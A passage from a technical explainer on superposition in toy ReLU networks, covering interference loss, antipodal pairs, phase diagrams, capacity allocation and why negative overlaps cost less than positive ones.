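One way to identify the active feature is to take the largest readout. Suppose $d$ unit directions are spaced evenly around a circle and only one feature is active, with a positive value $x$. Its own readout is $x$, and the next highest is $x \cos(360°/d)$, which is always smaller. The largest readout therefore identifies the feature correctly, however many directions there are.

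However, the margin shrinks quickly as features are added, from 69 percent of the signal for 5 features to about 0.2 percent for 100 and about 0.002 percent for 1,000. The directions must also have nearly equal lengths. With 100 features, a neighboring direction that is just over 0.2 percent longer gives a larger readout than the correct one. Because of such differences in the network trained on target features, the largest readout was correct for only 31 of the 100 features, even when each appeared alone.

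Classifiers work on this principle. They are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards a high readout for the correct class relative to the others. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied this loss for unit-length directions in a limit where only the closest competing class matters. They proved that in a plane, spacing the class directions evenly around the circle is best for any number of classes. In higher dimensions, the width needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. They also trained an image classifier with four classes and a two-dimensional final layer. It reached 90 to 92 percent accuracy on new images, depending on which classes were neighbors.

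Language models likewise choose among tens of thousands of tokens using far fewer dimensions. Without biases, a token can never have the largest readout if its direction vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the region enclosed by joining their endpoints). Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, tested 150 language and translation models for such tokens. They found some, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries, in 13 of the translation models.

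The loss is greater when the full ranking matters. Grivas and colleagues show that with four classes in a plane, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. For sets of features, the number of dimensions needed depends heavily on how small a margin is acceptable. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) considers search systems that score documents by inner products and must be able to rank any set of $k$ documents above all the rest. If the margin can be arbitrarily small, the number of dimensions needed depends on $k$ but not on the number of documents.

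None of this contradicts the proof, because in both cases something outside the linear map discards the false readouts. Choosing the largest readout is a nonlinear operation. A linear function of a sum is the sum of its values on the parts, but in the pentagon, the largest readout correctly identifies feature 1 or feature 3 when either is active alone and picks out feature 2 when both are active. With the target-only loss, the training procedure specifies which output counts.

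That choice is a reasonable last step for a classifier or for a language model picking its next token. It is less useful inside a network, where the next layer usually needs to compute with the values of several features at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features whose presence or absence can be determined by a linear boundary from features whose values a linear readout returns with a small error on every input. Features of the second kind can be inputs to further computations of the same sort, but separability alone does not ensure this.

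A ReLU after each readout overcomes the rank limit without selecting a single winner. In the triangle, activating each feature alone with value 1 gives the readouts $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$, $(-1/3, 2/3, -1/3)$ and $(-1/3, -1/3, 2/3)$. These vectors sum to zero, so they lie in one plane. The ReLU turns them into $(2/3, 0, 0)$, $(0, 2/3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2/3)$, which span three dimensions, so no matrix of rank 2 could produce them from the three inputs.

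## What a feature is worth and what its interference costs

Storing an extra feature in superposition reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to the readouts of others. A ReLU lets a network produce outputs that no linear model can, but superposition is still worthwhile only when the reduction in error is larger than the harm from interference.

### The two parts of the linear loss

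For a linear model with a tied readout, Elhage and colleagues write the loss, up to a constant factor, as

$$L \;\propto\; \underbrace{\sum_i I_i \,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2}_{\text{feature benefit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} I_j \,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2}_{\text{interference}} .$$

This is the previous section's squared distance between $M$ and the identity matrix, weighted by importance. Despite its name, the feature benefit term is a penalty. It equals $I_i$ if the network does not store feature $i$ and zero if it stores the feature along a direction of length 1, so the benefit of storing the feature is the reduction in this term.

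In the interference term, the weight $I_j$ is the importance of the feature whose readout is wrong, not of the feature that causes the error. Under a tied readout, two overlapping features disturb each other equally, and the pair contributes $(I_i + I_j)(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. Storing an unimportant feature can therefore add a lot to the interference term if it overlaps with an important one.

Suppose a one-dimensional layer already stores a feature of importance 1, and the network adds a second feature of importance $I$ in the opposite direction, also with length 1. Storing the new feature removes $I$ from the loss, but interference adds $1 + I$, so the loss rises by 1 whatever the value of $I$. Shorter directions reduce the interference, but as the previous section showed, a linear model with overlapping features can at best match one without overlap.

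### Sorting inputs by the number of active features

The ReLU loss has no equally compact formula, because the effect of a ReLU depends on which features are active together. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the inputs by the number of active features, $k$. If the features are independent, the probability that a particular set of $k$ features is active and all others are inactive is $p^k (1-p)^{d-k}$. The expected loss is then

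$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{d} p^k (1-p)^{d-k} L_k ,$$

where $L_k$ is the sum of the expected losses for all $\binom{d}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ active features.

On an input with no active features, every readout is zero, and the network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)$ for feature $i$ when the correct answer is zero. This gives

$$L_0 = \sum_i I_i \,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)^2 ,$$

which penalizes positive biases and has no effect on negative ones. The penalty matters most when features are rare, since most inputs are then blank. It keeps the constant guess for a dropped feature close to zero.

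On inputs with one active feature, whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss again has two parts:

$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 I_i \big(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + b_i)\big)^2 dx_i \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} \int_0^1 I_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i \, x_i + b_j)^2 dx_i .$$

The first sum measures how well the network returns the active feature. The second measures the false outputs for all the inactive ones. If the biases are zero, the integrals are easy to evaluate and leave

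$$L_1 = \frac{1}{3} \Big[ \sum_i I_i (1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i)^2 \Big] .$$

The bracket differs from the linear loss only by the ReLU around the overlap, so negative overlaps add no loss on these inputs. In the one-dimensional example above, adding the second feature now reduces the loss by $I$ without adding any loss from interference.

For the pentagon of unit directions with equal importance, the interference part of the bracket falls from 7.5 in the linear model to 0.95, because only the overlaps of 0.309 between neighbors still count. The best linear solution keeps two features and drops three, which gives a bracket of 3. On inputs with one active feature, the pentagon therefore has about a third of that solution's loss, even without biases.

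If all the stored directions have length 1, equal importance and zero bias, the feature benefit is fixed and only the second sum can change. Minimizing it resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere. Unlike the charges, two directions stop repelling each other once they are at least 90 degrees apart.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies the extreme case in which every input contains exactly one feature, and gives a closed formula for the loss with the biases included. In two dimensions, the formula is smooth around many of the solutions of interest, but not around squares, because neighboring features in a square have zero overlap, which is where the ReLU bends.

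How well $L_0$ and $L_1$ approximate the full loss depends on $dp$, the average number of active features. In the first experiment, with 20 features, about 99 percent of the non-blank inputs had a single active feature at $p = 0.001$, compared with about 31 percent at $p = 0.1$. A layer with a million features would need a far smaller $p$ for the one-feature term to dominate.

The comparison also depends on whether the loss includes errors on inactive features. A loss that ignores them, such as the one in the post *alternative models of superposition*, in effect removes the second sum in $L_1$.

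### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one dimension, we can calculate the full loss, including inputs on which both features are active. Suppose both features have importance 1 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when active. The network can store them as an antipodal pair, with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and zero biases. The hidden value is then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

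If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the output for the larger one is too low by the smaller value, and the output for the smaller one is zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The smaller value has a mean square of $1/6$, so the two squared errors add up to $1/3$ on average. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected total squared error is $p^2/3$.

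Alternatively, the network can store one feature perfectly and drop the other. The best constant guess for the dropped feature is its mean, $p/2$, and the expected squared error is its variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing is better when

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{4}{7} .$$

If each feature is either on (1) or off (0), two active features cancel completely and the network misses both, so the loss is 2 instead of $1/3$.

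| Feature values | Cost of antipodal pair | Cost of dropping one | Sharing wins below | Costs at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | $p^2/3$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p = 4/7$ | 0.0033 and 0.031 |
| On or off | $2p^2$ | $p(1-p)$ | $p = 1/3$ | 0.02 and 0.09 |

At $p = 0.1$, sharing reduces the loss by a factor of about nine for uniform values and 4.5 for on/off values.

The thresholds depend on what the network outputs for the dropped feature. Shi and colleagues consider an output of zero in the on/off case, which gives a loss of $p$ and raises the threshold to $1/2$, and they note that guessing the mean gives a lower loss. For uniform values, an output of zero gives a loss of $p/3$, and sharing would then have the lower loss at every $p$ below 1. So a comparison without biases makes superposition look better than it is when features are common.

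Slightly lengthening the antipodal pair's directions also makes up for some of the signal lost when both features are active, but the improvement is small. At $p = 0.1$, it reduces the pair's loss by about 0.3 percent, and it moves the threshold for uniform values only from 0.57 to about 0.58.

### Why the advantage grows as features become rarer

When $p$ is small, dropping a feature adds loss proportional to $p$, because the network makes an error whenever that feature is active. Storing two features as an antipodal pair adds loss proportional to $p^2$, because an error occurs only when both are active. Halving $p$ therefore halves the first loss and quarters the second. In a linear model, both losses are proportional to the variance, so their ratio stays the same.

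This argument holds only if interference causes no error when a single feature is active. A pentagon with zero biases fails this condition because its positive overlaps still cause errors on those inputs. Its loss falls only in proportion to $p$, though it remains well below the loss from dropping three features.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much larger ReLU networks described earlier. In networks too narrow to represent all the features, most of the loss comes from missing features and grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. In networks wide enough to represent them all, the loss comes from interference and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

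These results compare particular arrangements or rely on approximations. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds that hold for every choice of weights in a related model. The model has a tied readout, no biases, and equally important features with positive and negative values. Instead of applying a ReLU, it raises each readout to an odd power $r$, such as 3. This also suppresses weak interference, since cubing leaves a readout of 1 unchanged but turns 0.1 into 0.001.

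The bounds concern how far the loss can fall below that of a network that always outputs zero. Without superposition, or in any linear network, the reduction is at most of order $pm$. With superposition, it can reach order $pm^r$ if the features are rare enough, with $p$ below about $m^{-r}$. For the cube ($r = 3$) and a width of $m = 10$, that is roughly 100 times as much, ignoring constant factors that the proof does not determine.

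The construction behind this result stores about $m^r$ features, with overlaps of at most order $1/\sqrt{m}$. At $p = m^{-r}$, an average of about one feature is active per input, so the bounds are tight only where features rarely occur together. For more common features, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also optimized the weights numerically for 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions with the cube. The results matched the predicted scaling for rare features and were ambiguous for more common ones.

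### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues also varied the second feature's importance, $I$, in the one-dimensional model. They kept the first feature's importance at 1 while varying $I$ from 0.1 to 10 and $p$ from 1 to 0.01. For each combination of $I$ and $p$, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted whether the second feature was missing, shared the dimension or had it to itself. They call this plot a phase diagram, after the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

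They compared it with a theoretical diagram in which the network has only three options: $W = (1, 0)$, which drops the second feature, $W = (0, 1)$, which drops the first, and $W = (1, -1)$, the antipodal pair. For uniform values, the first two options cost $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$ and $p/3 - p^2/4$. The pair costs $(1 + I)p^2/6$, because both features have the same expected error. Sharing is the cheapest option when

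$$\frac{2p}{4 - 5p} \;<\; I \;<\; \frac{4 - 5p}{2p} .$$

At $p = 0.5$, this range runs from 0.67 to 1.5, so the features must be about equally important. It runs from 0.24 to 4.2 at $p = 0.3$ and from 0.06 to 17.5 at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 4/7$, the range shrinks to the single point $I = 1$, where all three options give the same loss. When $p$ is higher than that, the network should keep the more important feature and drop the other.

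The three loss formulas change smoothly with $p$ and $I$, but the option with the lowest loss switches where two formulas cross. At this boundary, the second feature jumps between having no direction and having one of full length. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, because the lowest achievable loss is continuous at the boundary but its slope changes suddenly. The trained networks showed similar regions and sharp changes.

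For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared options that drop one feature with options that pair two features and give the third its own dimension. They left out the triangle, in which all three features share both dimensions. This omission makes little difference for rare, equally important features with uniform values. The loss is about $p^2/3$ for a pair plus a dedicated feature and about $3p^2/8$ for an equilateral triangle of unit directions.

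The researchers found another abrupt change with five equally important features in two dimensions. Four features were active with probability $p = 0.05$, and the researchers varied how often the fifth was active. The features formed a pentagon, and the other four corners moved away from the fifth when it was more common than they were and closer when it was rarer. Once the fifth was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs. The loss curves of the two arrangements crossed at this point. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

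### McGrath's exact solution

Comparing three options cannot show whether a fourth would be better. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact expected loss of the one-dimensional model, without biases, for every pair of weights. He treated the zeros in the data separately from the other values and replaced the ReLU with a restriction on the region of integration, which left integrals that can be solved exactly.

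Many of the minima resembled one of the three options, but McGrath also found the solution described in the previous section. In that solution, both weights are close to $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the network outputs the average of the two values for both features. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime, and it occurs when both features are common and important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized this could happen without correlated features.

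For two equally important features, the confused solution has a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as dropping one feature and guessing its mean. Every entry of its matrix $M$ is $1/2$, so it is one of the orthogonal projections that have equal loss in a linear model. The confused solution needs no bias, but dropping a feature in a network without biases gives a loss of $p/3$. In such a network, the confused solution therefore beats dropping at every $p$, and it beats the unit antipodal pair when $p > 4/7$. With biases, dropping the less important feature always does at least as well, so the confused solution matters mainly for networks without them.

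The exact solution also shows that not every change is abrupt. McGrath found that the best weights moved smoothly between two of the familiar arrangements as sparsity changed, which explains a blurry area in the trained phase diagram near where the regions meet. The change between the antipodal and confused solutions, however, appeared discontinuous. Some combinations of sparsity and importance gave two separate minima, and training could reach the better one from far fewer starting points than the worse one. A phase diagram drawn from trained networks therefore partly reflects where training ends up, not only which solution is best.

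### Capacity as a limited budget

With many features, comparing every arrangement is impossible. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* treats the problem as one of dividing a fixed budget. An earlier section gave the formula for capacity when directions have length 1. For directions of any length, Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} ,$$

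where the sum includes $j = i$. Capacity is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, $1/2$ for each feature in an antipodal pair of equal lengths, and zero by convention for a dropped feature. It can be thought of as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, it is also the squared correlation between the feature's value and its tied linear readout.

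Total capacity still cannot exceed $m$. If row $i$ of $W^T W$ is scaled to length 1, the square of its $i$-th entry is $C_i$. All these rows lie in a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions, so $C_i$ is at most the squared length of the $i$-th coordinate unit vector's projection onto that subspace. These squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace. Scherlis and colleagues also show that a network can achieve any allocation of capacity in which each feature receives between 0 and 1 and the total is $m$.

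Scherlis and colleagues built on the work of Elhage and colleagues, who had already defined the same quantity and called it dimensionality. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The average number of dimensions per stored feature tended to stay at 1 or $1/2$ as sparsity changed. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at values such as $1/2$ for antipodal pairs, $2/3$ for triangles, $3/4$ for tetrahedra and $2/5$ for pentagons.

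Scherlis and colleagues derive the best allocation of capacity from its marginal benefit, which is how much the loss falls when a feature receives slightly more capacity. If two features both have capacities between 0 and 1, moving capacity to the one with the higher marginal benefit reduces the loss. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions therefore have the same marginal benefit, $\lambda$. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above $\lambda$ at full capacity, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below $\lambda$ even at zero capacity.

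Features share capacity only when it has diminishing returns, meaning each additional unit of capacity helps less than the one before. With increasing returns, it is better to represent one feature fully than to split capacity between two, and every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues calculated the returns using a model that has to compute a single number, $\sum_i a_i x_i^2$, instead of copying its input. Here $a_i$ measures the importance of feature $i$. The network takes $m$ weighted sums of the features, squares each sum, and adds the squares and a bias. The interference in this model consists of products such as $x_i x_j$, which appear when the network squares a sum of several features but are not in the target.

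For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$L = (\kappa - 1) \sum_i (\|w_i\|^2 - a_i)^2 + 2 \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

The loss again consists of feature benefit and interference, but here sparsity changes their relative weight. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, its kurtosis is $1/p$ times that of its active values, provided these have mean zero. Rarer features therefore give the feature-benefit sum more weight relative to interference.

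At $\kappa = 3$, both sums have weight 2, and the loss is twice the squared distance between $W^T W$ and a diagonal matrix with entries $a_i$. The network should therefore keep the $m$ most important features and drop the others, as in the linear case. When $\kappa \le 3$, sharing dimensions never improves on giving whole dimensions to the most important features. When $\kappa > 3$, the extra weight on feature benefit makes returns diminish, and features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

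If active values are uniformly distributed around zero, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, so sharing begins below $p = 0.6$. If they are 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, sharing begins below $p = 1/3$. These thresholds are close to those of the antipodal pair, $4/7$ and $1/3$, even though the tasks and nonlinearities differ.

The model also predicts which features share dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if $a_i > \lambda$, gets nothing if $a_i < 2\lambda/(\kappa - 1)$, and shares if $a_i$ is in between, where $\lambda$ is set so that the capacities add up to $m$. For evenly spread values at $p = 0.1$, the kurtosis $\kappa$ is 18, so the most important feature that shares can be at most 8.5 times as important as the least important one that does. At $p = 0.01$, this limit rises to about 90.

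### Which results extend beyond the quadratic model

The limit of $m$ on total capacity is a fact about vectors, so it holds for any network layer. The rule of equal marginal benefits is also general, provided that extra capacity never increases the loss and that a network can achieve every allocation within the budget. The threshold of 3 and the formulas for which features share are specific to the quadratic model. They rely on a special property of its loss, which is that the marginal benefit of capacity for a feature depends only on that feature's own capacity and length.

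Scherlis and colleagues tested how much of this carries over by training networks with quadratic, ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) functions, both on their own task and on the copying task of Elhage and colleagues. On their own task, all three functions produced an abrupt switch between dropped and dedicated features at low sparsity and a region of sharing at high sparsity. Some details of the diagrams changed with the function and the task.

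In the quadratic model, a feature's capacity rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important, whereas in the copying model it stays close to $1/2$ over a large region, presumably because of antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, the quadratic model always gives a feature its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others. In the copying model, a feature can be orders of magnitude more important than the others and still share a dimension, probably because three antipodal pairs fit six features exactly, while giving one feature its own dimension would force the other five into two. With five dimensions instead of three, such important features no longer share.

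Capacity cannot explain this preference for pairs, because it depends only on squared overlaps. If two features point in either opposite directions or the same direction, each has a capacity of $1/2$, and the quadratic model's loss is also the same for both arrangements. With a ReLU, zero biases and unit directions, however, the model makes no errors on opposite features when only one is active, whereas for features in the same direction it also outputs the inactive one at full strength.

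## Why negative interference is cheaper than positive

A ReLU sets only negative readouts to zero, so the error from interference depends on the interference's sign and on whether the feature being read is active.

Suppose feature $i$ has a direction of length 1 and a bias of zero. If its value is $x_i$ and the other features add interference $z$, the network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + z)$. The table gives the output for $z = 0.3$ and $z = -0.3$, both when the feature is absent ($x_i = 0$) and when $x_i = 0.7$.

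| True value | Interference | Readout | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inactive) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | correct |
| 0 (inactive) | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | false detection |
| 0.7 (active) | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | value understated |
| 0.7 (active) | +0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | value overstated |

Negative interference on an inactive feature causes no error, while the other three combinations of interference sign and feature activity each give a squared error of 0.09. Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" when only one feature is active. This is because the toy model's feature values are never negative, so a readout below zero is always too low, and replacing it with zero always brings it closer to the true value.

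*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one of two features is present and the network has to recognize that the other is absent, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and the network has to recognize both at the right strength. Simultaneous interference is less common when features are rare and independent. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the probability of alternating interference is roughly proportional to $p$, and that of simultaneous interference to $p^2$.

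For two features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can calculate the effect of the sign exactly. Let their directions have length 1 and an overlap of $a$ or $-a$, with zero biases. A positive overlap adds $a x_j$ to the readout of feature $i$ whenever feature $j$ is active, so the expected squared error on feature $i$ is $p a^2/3$. A negative overlap causes an error only when both features are active, and that error cannot exceed $x_i$, because the output stops at zero. The expected squared error is then

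$$p^2 \left( \frac{a^2}{3} - \frac{a^3}{6} \right),$$

which is $p(1 - a/2)$ times the error from the positive overlap. With $a = 1/2$ and $p = 0.01$, the positive overlap causes about 133 times as much error as the negative one.

The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to $p$. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* infers from this that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether superposition is worthwhile. This is right for negative overlaps, but the error from a positive overlap remains a fixed fraction of the benefit no matter how rare the features become, so sparsity alone does not make it negligible.

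### Three directions at 120 degrees

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how much a network can gain from negative overlaps. With unit lengths, they are

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),$$

and every overlap is $-1/2$. If only the first feature is active, with value $t$, then $h = (t, 0)$ and the three readouts are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU turns them into $t$, 0 and 0. By symmetry, the same happens for the other two features.

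Shi and colleagues point out that this recovery is exact at every strength. Doubling $t$ doubles the interference, but it stays negative, so the ReLU still removes all of it. Two dimensions therefore store three features without error, as long as no two are active together.

Without the ReLU, the same triangular arrangement is worse than dropping a feature. The two false readouts of $-t/2$ give a squared error of $t^2/2$ on every input with one active feature. A network that keeps two features at right angles and drops the third has an error of $t^2$ on a third of these inputs, for an average of $t^2/3$. Multiplying the triangle's readouts by $2/3$ also reduces its error to $t^2/3$, which is the tie described earlier for linear networks. The ReLU removes the remaining error while keeping the signal at full strength.

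Three directions separated by angles of 100, 120 and 140 degrees give exact recovery when one feature is active, just as three directions 120 degrees apart do, because all their overlaps are negative. Inputs with one active feature therefore cannot explain why trained triangles are equilateral. The preference for equal angles must come from inputs with several active features.

Training also favors angles of at least 90 degrees between feature directions. In the tied ReLU network of *Incidental polysemanticity*, where every input contains one feature, gradient descent pushes two directions apart only while their overlap is positive. These positive overlaps tend to shrink exponentially. Random starting directions have overlaps of both signs, so training removes the positive ones where it can and tends to leave the negative ones.

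### How many directions can overlap negatively

Negative overlaps do so little harm that a network would ideally give every pair of features one, but geometry limits how many features can be arranged this way. By a theorem that R. A. Rankin published in 1955, at most $m + 1$ directions in $m$ dimensions can all be more than 90 degrees apart.

*Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (Naszódi and Polyanskii, 2019) gives a short proof that uses the Gram matrix of inner products. Suppose $m + 2$ directions in $m$ dimensions all overlapped negatively, and let $G$ be their Gram matrix. If $\lambda$ is larger than every squared length, all entries of $\lambda I - G$ are positive, because subtracting $G$ reverses the sign of the overlaps and $\lambda$ exceeds every diagonal entry of $G$. By Perron's theorem, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with only positive entries occurs only once. But $G$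 has rank at most $m$ and no negative eigenvalues, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0 and occurs at least twice. The largest eigenvalue of $\lambda I - G$ is therefore $\lambda$ and also occurs at least twice, which contradicts Perron's theorem.

A regular simplex, the family of shapes that includes the equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron, reaches the limit of $m + 1$. *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (2017) defines a regular simplex as $n$ unit vectors in which every pair has an overlap of $-1/(n-1)$. This gives $-1$ for an opposite pair, $-1/2$ for a triangle and $-1/3$ for a tetrahedron. However, a single simplex holds only one more feature than orthogonal storage, or 4,097 features in a layer of width 4,096.

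A network can store more by dividing the layer's dimensions into groups at right angles to each other and placing a simplex in each. Every group adds one feature, so $g$ groups hold $m + g$ features without any positive overlap. Six dimensions can hold two tetrahedra (8 features), three triangles (9) or six antipodal pairs (12). Pairs give the most features because each group needs at least one dimension. Rankin also proved that $2m$ is the maximum for any set of directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart.

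Elhage and colleagues found such groups in their trained networks. Five directions in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle and a pair of opposite directions at right angles to it. The researchers found features that each occupied $2/3$ of a dimension, as in a triangle, and others that each occupied $1/2$, as in a pair. If all five features shared the space equally, each would occupy $3/5$. Because the groups are orthogonal, features in different groups don't interfere with each other, which limits how many contributions can add up in one readout.

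### When positive overlap is unavoidable

With more than $2m$ features in $m$ dimensions, some overlaps must be positive. The pentagon, with five directions in two dimensions, exceeds this limit, and so does the square antiprism, with eight directions in three. A result in *Stability of the simplex bound for packings by equal spherical caps* (Böröczky, Böröczky and colleagues, 2017) implies that at least one overlap must then be $1/(2m^2 - m)$ or more. In two dimensions this minimum is $1/6$, and the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.309. At a width of 4,096 the minimum is only about 0.00000003, so the theorem doesn't show that any overlap there is large enough to be harmful.

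A simpler calculation limits how far negative overlaps can outweigh positive ones. The squared length of the sum of all $d$ unit directions cannot be negative. Expanding it gives

$$\Big\| \sum_i w_i \Big\|^2 = d + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i \cdot w_j \geq 0 ,$$

so a feature's overlaps with all the others add up to at least $-1$ on average. With thousands of overlaps per feature, the positive and negative ones must nearly cancel in the sum.

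Positive and negative overlaps need not contribute equally to the squared error, because a few large negative overlaps can balance many small positive ones in the sum. In the pentagon, each feature's overlaps add up to $-1$, and negative overlaps account for about 87 percent of the total squared overlap. The negative share shrinks as more opposite pairs are packed into a layer. If the pairs form a tight frame, positive overlaps account for none of the squared overlap at $d = 2m$, a third at $d = 4m$ and 44 percent at $d = 10m$. The positive share approaches one half as more features are added, so the ReLU can then remove only about half of the squared interference based on sign alone.

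Accepting positive overlap can still be worthwhile. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* gives a formula for inputs with exactly one feature, in which only positive overlaps contribute to a feature's interference error if its bias is zero or negative. For six features in two dimensions, a square stores four features with no interference error, but dropping the other two gives a loss of 0.111. A pentagon reduces the loss to 0.069 and a hexagon to 0.048. The square's best bias is zero, while the pentagon and hexagon use negative biases, for reasons explained in the next section.

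An experiment by Prieto and colleagues is consistent with the limit of $2m$. They trained ReLU networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, and varied the width. At widths from 6 to 10, the networks arranged features in antipodal pairs. Six is the smallest width at which 12 directions can avoid positive overlap. At smaller widths, the networks followed the circular structure of the data, as linear networks did. The experiment is not a clean test of the limit, because the correlations can make positive overlap useful in itself.

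Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the same preference under adversarial training, which includes inputs altered to increase the loss. Toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions dropped more features under adversarial training than under ordinary training, and the features they kept had average total overlaps closer to $-1$ than those they dropped. Elimadi takes $-1$ as a sign of antipodal pairs, but features arranged in a triangle or a pentagon also have this total, as does any set of unit directions that sum to zero. In addition, the paper's printed formula sums over dimensions instead of features, so the exact values may be unreliable.

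In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained networks kept exactly the 30 strong features, few enough for 20 dimensions to hold without positive overlap, and the net interference was negative. However, the allowed perturbation was several times larger than the weak features' maximum value of 0.2, so the networks could have dropped those features just because they were weak, regardless of interference.

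### Features that can be negative

If feature values can be negative, a negative overlap no longer guarantees negative interference. In the 120-degree arrangement, suppose the first feature has the value $-t$ and the others are absent. The readouts are $-t$, $t/2$ and $t/2$. The ReLU sets the first to zero, which removes the active feature, and leaves the interference in the other two unchanged. The squared error is $1.5t^2$, which is worse than the $t^2$ from outputting zero everywhere.

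Part of this error arises because a ReLU cannot output a negative number. To separate that problem from interference, suppose the network only has to return the positive part of each feature, so the correct output for $-t$ is zero. The two false detections remain. If positive and negative values are equally likely, an overlap of $-1/2$ causes false detections as often as an overlap of $+1/2$, and only directions at right angles avoid them.

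Each signed feature can be treated as two non-negative ones, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, stored along the antipodal pair $w_i$ and $-w_i$. If $w_i$ overlaps negatively with $w_j$, it must overlap positively with $-w_j$. At most $2m$ directions can avoid positive overlap, so the layer can store only $m$ signed features this way, no more than it could store at right angles.

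Elhage and colleagues suggest this split for a network that computes absolute values of inputs between $-1$ and 1. A later section describes that network's asymmetric arrangement. Signed features can still be superposed, but the network must suppress interference based on its small size rather than its negative sign. The odd powers in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's model suppress small interference of both signs equally. Shi and colleagues caution that the ReLU's success with non-negative features does not establish how wide a layer must be for signed ones.

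Non-negativity restricts some features more than others. "Contains a dog" can be absent or present to some degree, but it has no natural negative value. A feature that runs from unfavorable to favorable naturally takes negative values, unless the network represents the two ends separately.

### When the affected feature is active

Negative interference also loses most of its advantage when the feature it affects is active. In the 120-degree arrangement, suppose the first two features have the values 1.0 and 0.4 and the third is absent. The readouts are 0.8, $-0.1$ and $-0.7$, so the network's output is too low for the first feature and zero for the other two, which is correct only for the third.

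When a feature is active, negative interference causes the same squared error as positive interference of equal size, as long as the readout stays above zero. The errors differ only because negative interference cannot push the readout below zero, while positive interference can raise it without limit. This lower limit explains the factor $1 - a/2$ in the earlier calculation for two features. With zero biases and both features always active, an overlap of $-1/2$ causes three quarters of the error that an overlap of $+1/2$ would.

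The advantage is largest for features that never occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of n-grams, specific sequences of $n$ words or tokens. Two different sequences of the same length cannot both end at the same position in a text, so a negative overlap between their features never causes an error there.

The training loss also has to penalize false detections. In *alternative models of superposition*, which used a target-only loss and a network with no ReLU, interference of $-0.3$ and $+0.3$ on the target caused the same loss.

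## How negative biases and thresholds filter interference

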